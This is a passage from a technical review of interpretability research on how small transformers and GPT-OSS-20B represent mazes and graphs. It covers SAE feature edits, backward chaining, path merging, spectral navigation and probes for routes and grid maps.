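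According to Spies and colleagues, removing connections fails in Stan because the prompts contain more connections than Stan can handle. Stan already gets the path wrong before any edit, so there is no correct behaviour for the edit to change. The failures are therefore not evidence that Stan's features are hard to switch off, and only Terry's results support the claim that adding connections works better than removing them.

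The researchers could have tested removal in Stan with sparser mazes. A small maze with one extra connection would contain a loop but stay within the lengths used in Stan's training.

### One more connection as text and as a feature

Spies and colleagues tested all the transformers from their training sweep on mazes with more connections than those in training. The only ones that generalised at all used rotary position encoding, as Terry does, rather than learned positions, as Stan does.

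In a full 5 by 5 maze, with 24 connections, the last semicolon is at position 96, the target at 102 and PATH_START at 104. A 25th connection moves them to 100, 106 and 108.

Stan's connectivity heads go wrong only after position 100, so in this case the first layer should store all 25 connections correctly. The failure would have to come later, perhaps in heads that use positions to find the origin or the target. With a longer list, the first layer would fail too.

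Switching on a feature avoids both problems because the prompt stays the same length. Stan can sometimes use a connection added this way even when it can't use the same connection in the prompt. The researchers conclude that its maze-solving generalises at least partly to larger sets of connections when the position embeddings don't interfere. Stan seems to be limited more by reading a long prompt than by finding a path through an extra connection.

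Loops alone are also unlikely to explain why every removal failed. The prompts in those tests were unusually long and contained a loop, whereas Stan had trained only on loop-free mazes. But adding a connection internally also creates a loop, and Stan still wrote the right path in 35 percent of those cases.

It isn't clear why Stan's success rate for additions is so low. To add a connection, the researchers switched on only the specific feature for that connection. They made the edit at semicolons, where the generic semicolon feature should already have been active. However, the SAE directions best matched the output of Stan's attention heads after the researchers subtracted 0.6 of the generic feature from the specific one. Adding that combination might imitate a real connection better than the specific feature alone.

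### Why removing a connection might be harder

Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer may rely more on present connections than on missing ones. This is possible, but it doesn't explain much. A missing connection is the model's only sign of a wall, so Terry could hardly solve 94.3 percent of its mazes if it generally ignored missing connections.

A better explanation, which the researchers don't discuss, is that removing a connection inside the model leaves it in the prompt. Setting feature 250 to zero changes the vector at a semicolon, but (1,2) and (1,3) are still next to each other in the adjacency list. Terry has five more layers that can attend to those two cells and recover the connection. Adding a connection doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the prompt marks the passage as closed.

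Something similar happened in the Othello model, which partly restored the original disc colours after an edit, and in the coding model that kept rereading its task from the prompt. To test the idea in Terry, researchers could switch off the connection's feature and also stop later layers from attending to its two cells. If removals then worked about as often as additions, the connection's text remaining in the prompt would be the likely reason for the earlier difference.

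The two edits also differ in strength. Adding a connection writes it at every semicolon at its maximum value, while removing one deletes a single copy. In a maze with 24 connections, the added connection appears 24 times and each real one once. Suppose that, when the path reaches (1,2), a head divides its attention equally among the semicolons that contain a connection to this cell. After the edit adds a connection between (1,2) and (1,3), all 24 semicolons contain it. Each real neighbour of (1,2) appears at only one of them, so it gets 1/24 of the head's attention.

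An edit this strong might push the model towards (1,3) whenever it reaches (1,2), rather than just marking the passage as open. Opening a passage that the correct path shouldn't use would test this. In the 3 by 3 maze, the route from (0,0) to (0,2) runs straight along the top row, and opening the wall between (0,0) and (1,0) doesn't change that. If the model went down to (1,0) after the edit, the added feature would be acting as an instruction to go there, whereas if it kept to the top row, the feature would be acting as information about the maze. Combined success rates for path-changing edits can't separate these possibilities.

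Loops could also make removals harder, because the prompt in a removal test contains a loop and Terry's training mazes had none. But the researchers counted only mazes that Terry had solved before the edit, so the loop had not prevented it from solving them. An addition also creates a loop inside the model, so both kinds of test involve unfamiliar mazes.

A related difference is that additions lead to shorter paths and removals to longer ones. Terry has already found the longer route before an addition test, but only the shorter one before a removal test. A removal test could therefore fail because Terry can't find the longer route, even if the removal worked perfectly. Given how well Terry solves ordinary mazes, this probably accounts for only a few percentage points, unless the removal mazes were unusually difficult.

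No one has tested any of these explanations directly, and several could be true at once. Spies and colleagues leave open whether the asymmetry is universal or depends on particular conditions.

### The earlier attempts with probe directions

A linear probe also provides a direction in the residual stream, which might be used to edit walls without an SAE. Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) showed that moving activations along a probe direction could change the model's representation of the Othello board. Spies and colleagues write that the earlier maze work had "struggled" to do the same.

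The 2024 paper reports this failure but gives no success rates or details of the attempts, so we can't tell how many edits the team tried, at which token and layer, or how large the edits were. The 2023 paper by Ivanitskiy and colleagues describes no edits with probe directions and leaves interventions to future work. The team's poster lists the causal role of the map as an open question.

As the previous section mentioned, Spies and colleagues blame the generic semicolon feature, which an edit along a single probe direction would also disturb. For example, suppose the directions for the connection and the semicolon feature each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the semicolon feature varies in strength, a probe has to ignore that variation to measure the connection accurately, so its weights should be perpendicular to the semicolon direction. But moving the vector along those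 weights far enough to add one unit of the connection also subtracts half a unit of the semicolon feature.

The best direction for detecting a feature isn't necessarily the best one for adding it. An SAE learns the two separately, with encoder weights for detecting a feature and a decoder direction for adding it back. The edits in Terry and Stan use the decoder direction. A probe trained only to detect a connection doesn't learn a separate direction for adding it.

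The edits may also have failed because of where they were made. The 2023 probes read the walls at PATH_START. If the edits were made at the same token, they left the connections stored at the semicolons unchanged. The model could have used those when writing the path, so even a perfect edit at PATH_START might have had no effect. Finding out whether the direction or the location was the problem would require training linear probes at the semicolons in Terry and Stan and editing along the probes' directions there.

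### From the stored connections to the path

The edits show that the path depends on the connections stored at the semicolons, at least in Terry and to some extent in Stan. They don't show how the model computes a path from those connections. It could search through them before its first step, or look up each cell's open neighbours when it gets there and choose between them by a rule of thumb.

Most successful additions would be compatible with either method. In the 3 by 3 maze, opening a wall shortens the route in 23 cases, or 46 counting both directions of travel. In 40 of these 46, the new route follows the old one until it turns off through the new passage. A model that only looked up the open neighbours of its current cell could find the passage at that point, and might take it because it leads towards the target.

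The other six cases are more informative. For example, the shortest route from (1,0) to (2,2) normally begins by going right to (1,1). If we open the wall between (2,1) and (2,2), it begins by going down to (2,0) instead. The new passage is still two steps away from (2,0), and (1,1) and (2,0) are equally close to the target in Manhattan distance. A model that reliably changed its first step after such an edit would have to be using a connection beyond the neighbouring cells. The success rates for Terry and Stan combine all kinds of cases, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

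Sorting the edits by the distance between the first changed step and the new passage would therefore be a good test of planning, and would need no new method. Repeating the edits after later layers would also help. If switching on a connection changed the first step when done after layer 2 but not after layer 4, the model would probably have read the connections for that step between those layers.

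## Path-finding circuits in trees and graphs given as edge lists

Researchers have trained models on nearly the same task without coordinates and, from these, proposed several ways a transformer could use stored connections to find a route. A maze without coordinates is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The prompt lists the edges, a start and a goal, and the model writes the path. The node labels are random, so the model can't choose a branch by heading towards the goal, as it could on a grid.

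### One step back from the goal per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a decoder-only transformer on binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then the goal, which is always a leaf, and finally the root, where the path begins. The model has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, with the same depth and width as hallway but only one attention head per layer. It was trained on 150,000 trees and produced the exact path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

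On the way down from the root, the model may have to choose between two children at every node. On the way up from the goal it never has to choose, because each node has only one parent. Take this small tree, with root A and goal G:

```
        A
       / \
      B   C
     / \   \
    D   E   H
        |   |
        F   I
        |
        G
```

In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent onto its child's token, so the vector at G in the edge "F G" now records the whole edge. This resembles what the connectivity heads do at semicolons in Stan and Terry. The same head copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. After that, each layer finds the edge that leads into the node it has just reached and copies the parent:

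| Layer | Copied to the last token | Nodes held there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, G | G |
| 2 | the parent of G | G, F |
| 3 | the parent of F | G, F, E |
| 4 | the parent of E | G, F, E, B |
| 5 | the parent of B | G, F, E, B, A |

This is backward chaining. After layer 4, the last token holds B, the correct first step, along with the rest of the route. A model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so a six-layer model can climb five. When the root is only four edges away, as here, the head in layer 6 stops climbing. It isn't clear how the model detects that it has reached the root. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier hackathon study with some of the same researchers, suggested that the MLPs check for this.

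Linear probes support the gathering step. They are scored by F1, which is 1 only if a probe finds every true case and raises no false alarms. At a child's token, the score for the edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parent's token, it was still only 0.19 after the first layer, because the child comes later in the text. At the path tokens, the score for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The prompt already contains the edges and the goal, so the probes show only that the first layer moves this information to useful positions.

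The evidence for the climb itself is causal. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, which is E in the example. Its output should then be interchangeable with the same head's output on any other tree that has E two edges above the goal, however different the rest of that tree is. The researchers made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

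recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss from uniform guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 percent of its performance. The test is demanding because a head that carried any other important information about its own tree would have failed it.

### Paths longer than the model is deep

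A tree with 16 nodes can have a path of up to 15 edges. For long paths, the model runs the same climb in parallel at other tokens, which the researchers call register tokens. Some are commas, and others are parent tokens whose vectors are free for other uses because the first layer has already copied their information to the child. At each register token, the model selects a node and climbs from there. At the last token, it then joins any stretches that overlap.

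Suppose the path has eight edges and runs from node n0 to n8. By the end of layer 4, the last token holds n8, n7, n6 and n5, and a register that started at n5 holds n5, n4, n3 and n2. Joining the two in layer 5 takes the model to n2, and one more step in layer 6 would reach n1, the correct first move. Without the register, the model would get only as far as n3.

Node labels are random, so whether a register starts in a useful place is largely a matter of luck. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from the node labelled 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. These registers also come before the goal in the text, so the model uses them to work out pieces of possible routes without any information about the goal.

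A linear probe recovered these pieces from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.8 percent. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers replaced the registers' vectors with those from another tree. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer paths, which a single climb doesn't have enough layers to complete.

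The registers complicate the distinction between given and computed facts. A stretch of route in a register is a computed fact that the model can use to choose a step, but the model computed it without any information about the goal. Someone who decoded such a stretch from a maze model could easily mistake it for a plan.

When neither method reaches far enough, the model uses a heuristic in its last two layers. The heads there attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises its parent's score and lowers its child's. Nodes already on the path also lose points. In the small tree, if every edge counted for one point, the scores at A would be 2 for B, 1 for C, 0 for E, F and H, and −1 for the leaves D, G and I. The model would therefore move to a child that has children of its own.

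This calculation ignores the goal, so it would favor B even if the goal were I. It is still a good guess on long paths, because a path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes. That leaves only three for wrong turns, and many of those turns will be leaves. Probes for the current node's children scored 0 after layer 4, 48 percent after layer 5 and 98 percent after layer 6, so the model collects information about the children late. When the researchers repeated the swaps but left the contributions of the heuristic and the registers intact, the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths.

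### How far the tree result carries over

The account is unusually complete, but it describes one model on edge lists in one order. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled lists but analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root, and they report only preliminary signs that it works similarly in other orders. In the leaves-to-root order, the edge into a node always comes before the edge into its parent, so tokens in the list can't attend to the edges above them. In other orders they can, and Sheshadri and colleagues saw the child token of one edge attend to the edge above it, then to edges further up in the next layers. A maze's adjacency list is always shuffled, so a maze model could do much of its path-finding at the tokens within the list.

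A bigger difference is that maze connections have no direction. A loop-free maze is also a tree, but its edge list doesn't show which of a cell's neighbours leads back to the origin. A model working back from the target would have to follow all of them and later discard the wrong ones. The tree model's vocabulary also has separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, which makes the right edge easier to find than in a maze, where a cell has the same token on either side of the arrow.

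The hackathon study has some evidence on the first of these points. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a six-layer model on strongly connected graphs, in which every node can reach every other, as in a fully connected maze. Its first three layers again had heads that attend to the goal, then to edges one step before it, then two steps before it. This suggests that backward chaining doesn't depend on having a single parent, but the evidence for this model comes only from attention patterns, not interventions.

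### Sets of reachable nodes that grow with each layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism that can reach much further with the same number of layers. They used directed acyclic graphs, in which edges have a direction and no route leads back to its start, but several routes may lead to the same node. The model outputs only the next node on a path to the goal. It has six layers with one head each and no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

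They measured a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. A model can choose correctly either by following the right branch to the goal or by following all the others to their ends. In the 3 by 3 maze from the first section, the path from (0,1) to (2,2) has three steps and the longest wrong branch has four, so the lookahead is 3.

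Performance depended heavily on the range of lookaheads in the training data. Ordinary random graphs rarely have a lookahead of more than 2, and a model trained on 883 million of them did badly at larger lookaheads, even at 5, which does occur in such data. The same architecture trained on graphs with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20 was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested.

In this model, the token for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, or from which it can be reached. In every layer, a node attends to another at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. This is path merging. On a path from n0 to n8, with every merge as large as possible, it compares with backward chaining as follows:

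| After layer | Path merging: set stored at n0 | Backward chaining: nodes at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n0 to n1 | n8 |
| 2 | n0 to n2 | n8 to n7 |
| 3 | n0 to n4 | n8 to n6 |
| 4 | n0 to n8 | n8 to n5 |
| 5 | complete | n8 to n4 |
| 6 | complete | n8 to n3 |

In layer 3, n0 attends to n2, which already holds n3 and n4. In layer 4, n0 attends to n4, which holds everything up to n8. The reach doubles with each layer because all the nodes extend their sets at the same time. To choose a first step at a fork, the model also has to determine which neighbour's set contains the goal.

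The real model doesn't double its reach every time. The share of merges that join the largest available sets is well below 100%. The paper points out that the model doesn't need to do better, since it has more layers than its graphs require. This may also explain why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

### Rebuilding the computation from attention weights

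Saparov and colleagues began by changing attention weights in the last layer rather than by probing for reachable sets. For each input, they set one weight at a time to zero and then to a large value, and kept the weights that mattered for the model's answer. They did the same in earlier layers, also keeping any weight that affected the important ones in the last layer. To find out why a token attends to another, they replaced node labels in the prompt with an unused label, or removed positions, and checked whether the match between the two tokens weakened. Linking these results from the first layer to the last shows which nodes each token has information about.

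They applied the method to 2,000 new graphs for each model and counted a graph as explained if every node on the correct path had an unbroken chain of merges leading to the last token. The method explained almost all graphs for the models that had learned to search, but not for a network with random weights.

The control is reassuring, but finding such a chain doesn't show that it alone produces the answer. The analysis discards attention operations that fit neither a merge nor a copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and the researchers accept that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics. Testing weights one at a time is also less direct than Brinkmann and colleagues' method. An equivalent test would swap whole reachable sets between graphs and check whether the answer changed as predicted.

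### Depth limits and what models learn

In theory, path merging lets transformers search very far through a graph, but they fail to learn it on larger graphs. For each graph size, the researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random initializations, using 236 million examples per model. The share of models that learned the training task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did no better on graphs of up to 31 nodes, and decoder-only models with rotary position embeddings also failed to learn the task as graphs grew. Writing out a depth-first search step by step reduced the number of layers needed to three, but the models still struggled with larger graphs.

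The theoretical limits are a poor guide to what a trained model will do. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that there are weights with which a transformer with L ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(L−3) steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses a different setting, in which L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L steps apart.

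| Mechanism | Reach with L layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining at one token | L − 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Ma and Sojoudi's construction | 1 + 2^(L−3) | 9 | 513 |
| Path merging with perfect doubling | 2^(L−1) | 32 | 2,048 |
| Graph connectivity theory | 3^L | 729 | 531,441 |

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) describes models that reason in a series of vectors before they answer. Each vector holds all the nodes reached so far, but extends the parallel search by only one step rather than doubling its reach.

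Only the first row is restrictive for mazes. Even without walls, 22 percent of pairs of different cells on a 6 by 6 grid are more than five steps apart, and walls make the routes longer. A six-layer maze model that relied entirely on backward chaining at one token would often run out of layers when predicting the first step, though it could sometimes still predict correctly if the wrong branches were short.

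### Choosing edges by distance

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied models that seem too shallow for either mechanism. They trained two-layer decoder-only transformers to write shortest paths in connected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The graphs are undirected and can contain loops, and a marker follows each edge in the input, like the semicolon in a maze's edge list. After training on about a million examples, the two-layer models reached 99.42 percent accuracy on 500,000 examples from new graphs. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

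The proposed explanation uses the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the original edges share a node. If A is the matrix that records which nodes of the line graph are joined, and D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal, then the Laplacian and its normalised form are

L = D − A

L̄ = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L̄ with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge a few coordinates, and well-connected edges tend to be close together. In the graph a–b–c–d, the first of these eigenvectors gives the edges ab, bc and cd the coordinates 0.71, 0 and −0.71, which puts them in order along a line.

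Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation, which chooses each move without working out the steps between the current node and the target. It compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target, then moves along the current node's edge that is closest to a target edge. For example, to go from b to d, it compares ab and bc with cd. The edge bc is 0.71 away from cd and ab is 1.41 away, so it moves to c.

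Two findings led them to this algorithm. First, some heads in the second layer attend to the markers of edges at the current node, and others to those at the target. In the four-head model, normalised attention averaged 0.75 for edges at the current node and 0.03 for other edges, while the figures for the target were 0.87 and 0.04. Second, the distances between the markers' vectors after the first layer, averaged over 100 relabelled and shuffled versions of each graph, had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the edges' spectral coordinates.

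There are good reasons to doubt that the model computes anything spectral. In the first layer, every edge marker starts with the same vector and therefore has the same query. A marker can copy the two nodes just before it, but it can't search the list for other edges that share them. One such layer seems unlikely to find the eigenvectors of a whole graph. Edges that share a node would get similar vectors because their markers copy that node, as happens at Stan's semicolons. In graphs this small, that probably produces a good part of the correlation.

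The algorithm's accuracy of 99.32 percent is close to the model's, but that doesn't settle the matter either. A single eigenvector was enough for about 80 percent of graphs, but the researchers seem to have chosen a larger number separately for each of the others, and a fixed number might well be less accurate. The algorithm and the model could also make different mistakes despite their similar accuracy. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* checked this for DT-Net, a recurrent maze solver, whose output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where dead-end filling fails.

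Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction. A graph with 10 nodes has up to 45 edges, and they reasoned that the vectors need more than 45 dimensions to represent the Laplacian. Models with 64 dimensions or more learned the task. A model with 32 dimensions failed when the number of edges was not limited or was limited to 35, but succeeded with limits of 15 and 25. The prediction was correct, but it would also follow from any method that needs a separate direction for each edge.

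Two layers can handle paths of up to ten nodes, which is less surprising given that the longest paths offer few wrong turns. A shortest path through nine of ten nodes, for example, leaves only one node off the path. The models' accuracy dipped on paths of four to eight nodes, where there is more room for a wrong choice.

### What a probe at PATH_START might find

Nobody appears to have published a path-finding circuit for a transformer that solves text mazes. The overview of maze research in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* covers maps, embeddings and adjacency heads but no circuit for the route, and Spies and colleagues traced only how their models store connections. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) analyses how transformers track their position from past moves. The nearest equivalent is in a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, which Taufeeque, Tucker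 and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores future moves in dedicated channels and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal.

Any prediction for mazes is therefore an inference from graphs:

| | Considers future steps before choosing | What a probe might find before the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | yes | cells leading back from the target, one more per layer |
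| Path merging | yes, on many branches at once | which cells are within reach of which, mainly at the connections |
| Spectral navigation | no | how far apart two connections are, but no list of steps |

Backward chaining gives the clearest prediction. In the tree model, the last token of the prompt is the root, so the model has to choose a direction there. In a maze prompt, PATH_START comes after the target but one token before the model has to choose a direction. Since the tree model copies the goal to every token after it, a maze model might start working back from the target at PATH_START as well. If so, in the 3 by 3 maze with target (2,2), a probe there should find (1,2) after layer 2 and (0,2) after layer 3. On long routes, it should find cells near the target and miss those near the origin. A model that planned forwards from the origin would show the opposite pattern.

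Path merging would be harder to detect. A set has no order, so a probe could show that a cell is reachable without showing at which step the path reaches it. The stored sets also don't depend on the target, so most of the evidence would be in the adjacency list. PATH_START might contain no route even if the model had searched the maze thoroughly.

The mechanism would also have to work differently in a maze. Edges in the graphs studied by Saparov and colleagues have a direction, so many nodes have no path to the target. In a fully connected maze every cell can reach every other, so large enough sets of reachable cells contain the target for every neighbour of the origin. Smaller sets don't always help. If the target is six steps from the origin, it is five steps from the correct neighbour and seven from a wrong one. A set that extends four steps from either neighbour misses the target, and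 one that extends eight steps includes it.

A maze model could avoid this by storing, for each connection and direction, which cells lie beyond it, meaning the cells on that branch if the maze has no loops. The last few semicolons are the natural places to probe for this information, because the causal mask prevents earlier ones from attending to the rest of the list.

A model that used spectral navigation would have no path to decode. A probe might predict the distance to the target and perhaps the next step, but it should predict later steps no better than one could from those two facts alone. Failing to decode a route at PATH_START would therefore be evidence against backward chaining on short paths, but little evidence against the other two mechanisms.

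## Decoding the route: a tree-maze agent and a language model on grids

Nobody has published a route probe for the text-maze transformers, but two groups have run similar probes on other networks that navigate. One group probed a small transformer that learns its way around a new maze from the record of a random walk. The other probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. Neither network learned to write out maze paths, and both choose one move at a time. The small transformer seems to work out a route in advance. The evidence that the language model plans is much weaker, mainly because the probes may have relied on facts in the prompt.

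### A maze learned from memories

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find a reward in mazes shaped like binary trees. The test maze has 127 states on seven levels, with the reward at one of the 64 leaves. At each state the agent can stay, go up to the parent, or go down to the left or right child. The design comes from experiments with mice, which learn such mazes very quickly.

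The model gets no list of connections. Instead it gets the record of a random walk through the maze, up to 800 steps long in training, with one memory token for each step:

(state, action, next state, reward)

Each state is a list of ten random numbers that changes from maze to maze, so the model can't recognise a place from training. A query token with the agent's current state follows the memory tokens, and the model outputs the best action in that state. Its weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about a new maze comes from the record in its input. This is called in-context reinforcement learning.

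A memory token shows one connection and whether it led straight to the reward. The model has to compute whether that connection lies on the path from the root to the reward. This matters only at the six states where the agent should go left or right towards the reward. At every other state except the reward, the best move is up. An agent that always goes up would be right at about 95 percent of states but never reach the reward. When Fang and Rajan removed the reward from the record, their model went up by default everywhere except at the root.

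### Tags on the path to the reward

The researchers fitted linear probes to the memory tokens to predict whether each step was on this path, in either direction. They used about 600 mazes and kept a tenth of them for testing. The score was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of on-path steps identified + share of off-path steps identified)

The tree has 126 connections, and only six are on the path. A probe that always predicted "off the path" would be right for 95 percent of connections, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent. Balanced accuracy therefore corrects for this imbalance, unlike the plain accuracy that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used for jirpy's walls.

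Fang and Rajan plot the balanced accuracy at the input to each layer but don't give the numerical values. They describe the path as one of two facts that the probes decode well, and the accuracy improves from layer to layer. The input to the first layer is a useful baseline because each of its vectors contains only its own step.

They also sort the results by distance from the reward. Accuracy improves first for the nearest and farthest steps, and later for those in between. They conclude that neighbouring memory tokens share information and that a tag meaning "on the path" spreads outwards from the reward.

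The count of states at each distance suggests a simpler explanation for part of this pattern:

| Steps from the reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States at that distance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 105 |
| States on the path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

States more than six steps from the reward are never on the path, so the model can rule them out with only a rough estimate of the reward's location. Close to the reward, the model has few wrong branches to exclude. The middle distances would be hardest for almost any method, so the order in which accuracy improves is only modest evidence that a tag spreads from the reward.

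The number of layers is another difficulty, because the model reads the tags in its third layer and they have to be ready after two. If the tags spread by one connection per layer, as in the backward chaining that Brinkmann and colleagues found, they would cover only three of the six connections on the path. They would reach further if the model merged longer stretches of the path, but Fang and Rajan don't trace the mechanism in enough detail to show whether it does.

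The model may also get some help from its input, because the researchers gave nearby states similar numbers. A memory token could roughly estimate its distance from the reward by comparing states, without following any connections. The researchers retrained the model with unrelated numbers and found similar results in several other analyses, but they don't report path probe results for that version.

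A memory token can attend only to earlier ones, so steps that the agent took before it first found the reward can't have a tag. Tags can appear only on later steps, such as those on the way back up from the reward. The researchers collected their examples by working backwards from the end of each walk, which favours these later steps.

### Limiting what the model can read

To find out which memory tokens the model needs, Fang and Rajan restricted what the query token could attend to in the last layer. They did this at states on the path and measured the change in the model's loss over 50 mazes:

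| Memory tokens the query could attend to | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| All that contain the current state | none |
| Only those on the path, walked towards the reward | none |
| Only those on the path, walked away from it | none |
| Only those off the path | worse |

The model can therefore choose correctly between left and right in its last layer without reading anything about the states further along. The query token had not already collected the answer in the first two layers, because the output would then have stayed correct under the last restriction too.

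The third row covers steps away from the reward, where the recorded action is "up" but the correct answer is "left" or "right". The model therefore also needs the inverse action, the one that undoes the step, and this is the other fact that the probes decode well. Finding this action takes little computation. The walk starts at the root, so the agent must have come down into a state before going up from it, and an earlier memory token records whether it turned left or right.

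These restrictions are a causal test, but they select whole tokens rather than tags. Many off-path tokens record a turn into the wrong branch, so they differ from on-path tokens in more than the tag. The researchers could have tested the tag itself by adding the probe's "on the path" direction to the tokens of a wrong branch and checking whether the agent went that way. It would also help to know what the model did when restricted to off-path tokens. Going up would suggest that it found no tag and used its default, while taking the wrong branch would suggest that it copied the recorded turn.

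### A route without planning at the last moment

Fang and Rajan conclude that their model doesn't plan in the usual sense. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each memory token influenced a decision, and found that the influence was concentrated near the current state and the reward. Preventing the query token from attending to the states in between didn't hurt performance. In their view, a model that planned a path when asked for a move would need those states.

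This is reasonable if planning means only what happens at the query token. But the memory tokens come before the query, so the model has tagged the route before it receives the agent's position. If the tags work as the researchers propose, they are a path representation that the model computes in advance and looks up when it has to move.

A text-maze model couldn't do quite the same thing, because its prompt gives the target after the adjacency list, so the semicolons can't mark which connections lead to the target. They could if the prompt gave the target first, so that order would be worth trying with a path probe.

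Fang and Rajan also trained the same kind of model on open 5 by 5 grids, where the agent needs only the direction of the reward to reach it. This model didn't compute a route. Their probes recovered the agent's position and the angle to the reward, and the model took shortcuts through unfamiliar cells in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent by chance.

### Reading a grid from GPT-OSS-20B

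Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map, a goal and a plan in GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model. The figures here are from the May 2026 revision of the study, which was first released in February. The model receives a square grid with one token per cell, writes out its reasoning and answers with one move, then repeats the process with the updated grid. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Across all grid sizes, the figure was 66.6 percent on the grids with the most walls, which are mazes without loops.

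The researchers saved the vectors at three tokens that mark the boundary before the model's next output, once before its reasoning and once after. They trained a probe to label a cell as wall, open, agent, goal or padding outside the grid, given these vectors and the cell's coordinates. They mostly used layer 15, where the probe's labels were most accurate.

A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70 percent of cells, with a peak of 75.7 percent on 11 by 11 grids. The paper reports 39.1 percent for a linear probe in the same setting, but the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues seems to give that figure for 15 by 15 grids and 31.6 percent for 11 by 11. Either way, the hidden layer improves accuracy by about 30 points or more.

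The poster also breaks down the accuracy before and after reasoning. Recall is the share of real cells of a type that the probe finds, and precision is the share of its labels that are correct:

| | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68% | 68% | 87% | 75% |
| Open | 81% | 51% | 74% | 72% |
| Agent | 85% | 55% | 21% | 5% |
| Goal | 83% | 56% | 15% | 4% |

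Overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent. Precision for the goal was low because, before reasoning, the probe labelled five or six cells as the goal in a typical grid. These cells were mostly close to the real goal. The most probable cell was on average less than two steps away from it, even on 15 by 15 grids, where two random cells are about ten steps apart. The vectors therefore contain the approximate position of the goal.

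The accuracy for all cells is harder to judge because the researchers give no majority-guess baseline. If the outer ring is always wall, as in the sample grid in their prompt, a probe can get those cells right without any information about the particular grid. The ring makes up 24 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid and 56 of the 225 in a 15 by 15 grid.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next move. This is plausible, because by the end of its written reasoning the model has usually chosen a move and has less need for a map. But the model can still read the grid in the prompt, so lower probe accuracy at three tokens doesn't mean that it has lost the map.

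### Does the gap show a nonlinear map?

Arghal and colleagues take the difference between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. The design of the linear probe gives a better explanation. It adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so its preference for "wall" over "open" is

score(wall) − score(open) = w · v + f(x, y)

Here v is the activation vector, w is a list of fitted weights, and f depends only on the coordinates. Suppose (2,3) is a wall and (4,5) is open in one grid, and the two are swapped in another. Then f must be higher at (2,3) than at (4,5) to label the first grid correctly, and lower to label the second correctly. No probe of this form can therefore label both grids correctly, even if the vector encodes every wall linearly.

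A hidden layer removes this restriction because it can combine the coordinates with the activations. For example, it can learn to use one part of the vector for cell (2,3) and another for (4,5). Training a separate linear probe for each cell, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for jirpy's walls, would also remove it. Until somebody trains separate probes on GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between 39 and 70 percent is very little evidence about the geometry of its map.

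The nonlinear probe's success shows that the vectors contain information about the particular grid, since no fixed guess could locate the goal so well. It doesn't show that the model arranges this information as a map or uses it to choose a move. The probe's extra power is fairly harmless when decoding cells, because the prompt gives the type of every cell and the probe only has to find a stored fact. It is a much bigger problem when decoding routes, because a small network that reads the positions of the agent and the goal can easily learn for itself that a goal further right usually means moving right.

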